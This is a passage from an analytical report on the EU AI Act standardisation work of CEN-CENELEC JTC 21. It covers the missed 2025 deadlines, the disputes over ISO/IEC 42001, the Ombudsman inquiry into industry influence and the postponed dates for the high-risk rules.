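Hallensleben replied to this concern that JTC 21 would write EU-specific standards "with references to ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards." The October 2025 draft takes its machine learning terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and most of its management terms from ISO's common template for management systems. According to Smith, it also contains notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. However, it has no normative references, so no clause requires a provider to follow an ISO/IEC standard. The notes help a company reuse its existing work, but they do not make an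 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proof of compliance with Article 17.

The effect on expertise is harder to judge. Hallensleben put the number of experts working directly in JTC 21 at about 200 in May 2025. He said the work needed people ranging from AI specialists to those who can write and build consensus, and asked who in practice has the time. The committee gave up direct help from SC 42's American, Chinese and other non-European members on the two subjects where it had refused joint development. The loss was probably smaller on risk management than it would have been on, say, testing neural networks. The JRC described the focus on risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights as new to AI standardisation, so SC 42 had no finished method to offer.

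Hallensleben's three mismatches are a good argument against adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but a weaker one against a European supplement that added only what Article 17 requires and ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A supplement would have spared companies a second set of general management clauses. But to write it, JTC 21 would have had to replace the definition of risk, make optional controls compulsory and draft the missing elements from scratch. It would also have had to deal with the Commission's rule that a clause which merely refers to another standard can't be presented as covering the law.

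## The missed 2025 deadline and how participants explain it

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver standards on all ten subjects. They missed that deadline and also missed the extended one four months later. EN 18286, the first standard JTC 21 wrote for the Act, appeared in July 2026.

The first deadline was hard to meet by the committee's own estimate. The request allowed 23 months, but JTC 21's business plan gave three to five years as the normal time. At that pace, work that began on the day of the request would have finished between May 2026 and May 2028. The law was also still changing for part of that time. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so JTC 21 had the final text for less than a year before its standards were due.

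### Two deadlines and a new calendar

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. In February 2025, JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity, datasets, quality management and bias. By April the Commission had assessed all but the draft on bias. In its newsletter that month, ETUC told readers to expect delays. It still thought the drafts would enter public enquiry one after another over the summer, but none of them did.

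The European Commission replaced the first deadline only after it had passed. Its new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), called the subject matter "technically complex and novel" and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The enquiry on the quality management draft later took twelve weeks, so even a draft that entered enquiry on the day of the decision would have missed the new deadline. JTC 21 had no requested standard in enquiry until 30 October, two months after that deadline.

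At its Copenhagen plenary that November, the committee presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. ETUC's December newsletter gives the position of each draft:

| Standard | Route | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Home-grown | In enquiry |
| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Parallel, ISO/IEC in the lead | In enquiry |
| Evaluating language systems (ISO/IEC 23282) | Parallel, ISO/IEC in the lead | Committee draft, before enquiry |
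| Trustworthiness, two parts | Home-grown | Enquiries planned for 23 January and 11 February 2026 |
| Risk management | Home-grown | Draft due in mid-December |
| Conformity assessment | Home-grown | Draft due in December, enquiry by February |
| Cybersecurity | Home-grown | Under redrafting after a Commission review |
| Datasets; bias | Home-grown | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

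By July 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. The other standards in the table that JTC 21 drafted itself were still in development, and none is confirmed to have been published since. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. EN 18286 took about 24 weeks from the end of its enquiry to its adoption. At that speed, a draft had to finish its enquiry by mid-July to be ready by the end of the year.

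### The emergency measures of autumn 2025

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened twice. First, on 30 September 2025, they paused new projects outside the Commission's request, even though they accepted that some proposals met a market need. According to ETUC, the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry. A working group must also finish resolving the comments on its requested standards before it can start anything new.

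The second package followed at a joint meeting on 14–16 October. The Boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could still make final comments on each text before it went to enquiry. The Boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the national bodies approved it at enquiry.

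CEN and CENELEC explained that if the vote was skipped, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. A company could therefore buy a standard with faults that the national bodies had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

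Some experts in the working groups objected to the Boards' decisions. ETUC reports that the chair drew up an implementation plan with the working group convenors and project leaders to take account of the experts' concerns, but doesn't say what those concerns were.

EN 18286 went through a Formal Vote, which closed 20 weeks after the enquiry ended. Skipping the vote could have saved at most those 20 weeks, which gave the working group a chance to resolve comments before publication.

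### Too few experts, or too many disagreements

At the Copenhagen plenary, officials from DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee had over 1,000 experts, but only about 200 worked directly in JTC 21 by Hallensleben's count. ETUC's newsletters contain some support for the Commission's view. The group drafting the dataset standard was still asking for more contributions in December 2025. An EU-backed project offered to pay experts to attend meetings and help with drafting, but its call for applications closed on 27 March 2025, about a month before the first deadline.

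The experts who did take part were under strain. In March 2025 JTC 21 issued one paper on managing stress from heavy workloads and another on running large meetings. The second suggests that the committee's size was itself a difficulty. By December the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. More technical experts might have helped write better clauses, but might also have sent in more requests.

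Hallensleben's explanation fits this evidence better. As chair, he has pointed to participants' differing interests and unequal resources, and to international texts written for another purpose. The last point is strongest for quality management, where the Commission's doubts about ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2024 left JTC 21 about a year to write a replacement.

### The drafts the Commission sent back

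The European Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry that about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed the drafts in February 2025 against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Ten weeks before the deadline, that left little time to correct such substantial faults, especially as changing how two standards fitted together could mean reopening both.

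Some of the criteria are demanding for AI. Tests must be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. That suits a standard for a machine much better than one for quality management, because Article 17 is about the provider's own procedures.

The cybersecurity draft had trouble again later in the year, when the Commission reviewed it before enquiry and found that it needed a series of improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. At Copenhagen the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard in this way before enquiry. This adds a step for drafters who are already late, but it reduces the risk that the Commission will reject a finished standard. According to the Commission,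 such rejections and further revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards.

The Commission leaves its part in the timetable out of its explanation. It asked for standards while the Act was still a bill, and it issued the request based on the final law eight weeks after the first deadline had passed. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, so it could follow the work closely. Hallensleben also speaks as the committee's chair, and he attributes most of the difficulty to causes outside its management. The explanations are compatible, because the short timetable made some delay almost certain, and disagreements and rewrites made it longer.

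### The complaint about industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, was more concerned with who was writing the standards. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission had failed to make the process open. Outsiders can't see which organisations JTC 21's experts work for, and the group wanted consultants to disclose their clients. It also asked for minutes and working documents to be public, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

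The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards would involve technical choices and broader ones about safety and fundamental rights. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

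In its reply, the Commission accepted that duty but said it had no power to interfere in technical content. It defended the role of industry by arguing that companies have the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. It said that applying the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules would shut out the companies that provide AI systems. The Commission also says that JTC 21 has too few technical experts, which makes this argument hard to dismiss. But the shortage may also make the committee depend more heavily on the companies that can supply experts.

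The Commission's figures do not settle whether industry dominates. It cited a questionnaire by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the public cannot check the results because they are on an internal platform. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time each person can spend on drafting. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

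Large companies may have the most influence over the wording, but they do not run the committee alone. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association for small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

Anjinho was satisfied with much of the Commission's reply but not with its answers on openness. In April 2026, she asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She issued her decision on 25 November. The case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She found that the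 Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

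The complaint was about fairness and did not accuse companies of slowing the work. Outsiders would find it difficult to test such an accusation while experts' affiliations remain secret. But the inquiry and the delay put conflicting pressures on CEN and CENELEC. Less than three weeks after Anjinho began asking about inclusiveness, the Technical Boards handed the most delayed drafts to a small group.

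### Did drafting in Europe cause the delay?

Most of the late drafts were JTC 21's own, and writing a new standard takes longer in principle than adopting one. But the quality management draft, which JTC 21 also wrote itself, went to enquiry 19 days before the date ISO had set for the logging draft.

That lead is weak evidence that European drafting was faster, because the quality management text overtook the logging draft only after the drafting had ended. ISO registered the logging draft on 17 September, four weeks before JTC 21's working group agreed on the quality management text. The logging draft then waited two months for translation and the start of the ballot, while the quality management text went out in 16 days.

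The quality management project started later than the logging project, which was already under way in early 2024. ETUC reported JTC 21's approval of the quality management project that September. JTC 21's own quality management standard therefore probably took less time overall, but its drafters could work from ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO's common template for management systems.

The same working group was responsible for the conformity assessment and quality management projects, and ETUC reported their approval together. In December 2025 the quality management draft was in enquiry, while the conformity assessment project was relaunching its editorial team. JTC 21 drafted both itself, so the choice between adopting and drafting can't explain why one was further along.

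International projects also ran late. ETUC described the transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, as ready for publication in April 2025. It was still unpublished in the autumn because of what ETUC called "important administrative delays", and came out at the end of the year. Work with ISO/IEC on the standard for evaluating language systems began in early 2024, but the standard had not reached enquiry by December 2025.

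None of this shows how long SC 42 would have needed to write a suitable risk management standard, because JTC 21 declined to develop one jointly. The subjects also differ in difficulty. JTC 21 tended to write its own standards where the international work fitted the Act worst, so some of them would probably have taken a long time whoever wrote them. JTC 21's own standards also had to satisfy the Commission, whereas the joint logging standard didn't have to cover the requirements of Article 12, which could go in a separate European text.

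Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been quicker, but JTC 21 would have met the deadline without supplying what the Commission had asked for. Drafting in Europe added work, especially where JTC 21 chose it late, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main cause of the delay.

### New dates for the high-risk rules

The missing standards became a reason to change the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once harmonised standards and other support were available. The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of June.

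The regulation delayed the start by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, it delayed the start by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028.

These dates do not depend on JTC 21. If the risk management standard is still missing in December 2027, the provider of the hiring tool will have to show another way that it complies with Article 9. The Commission could write its own common specifications, which would also give a presumption of conformity, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the Commission extends or replaces it, JTC 21's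 mandate will end nine months before the first postponed obligations apply.
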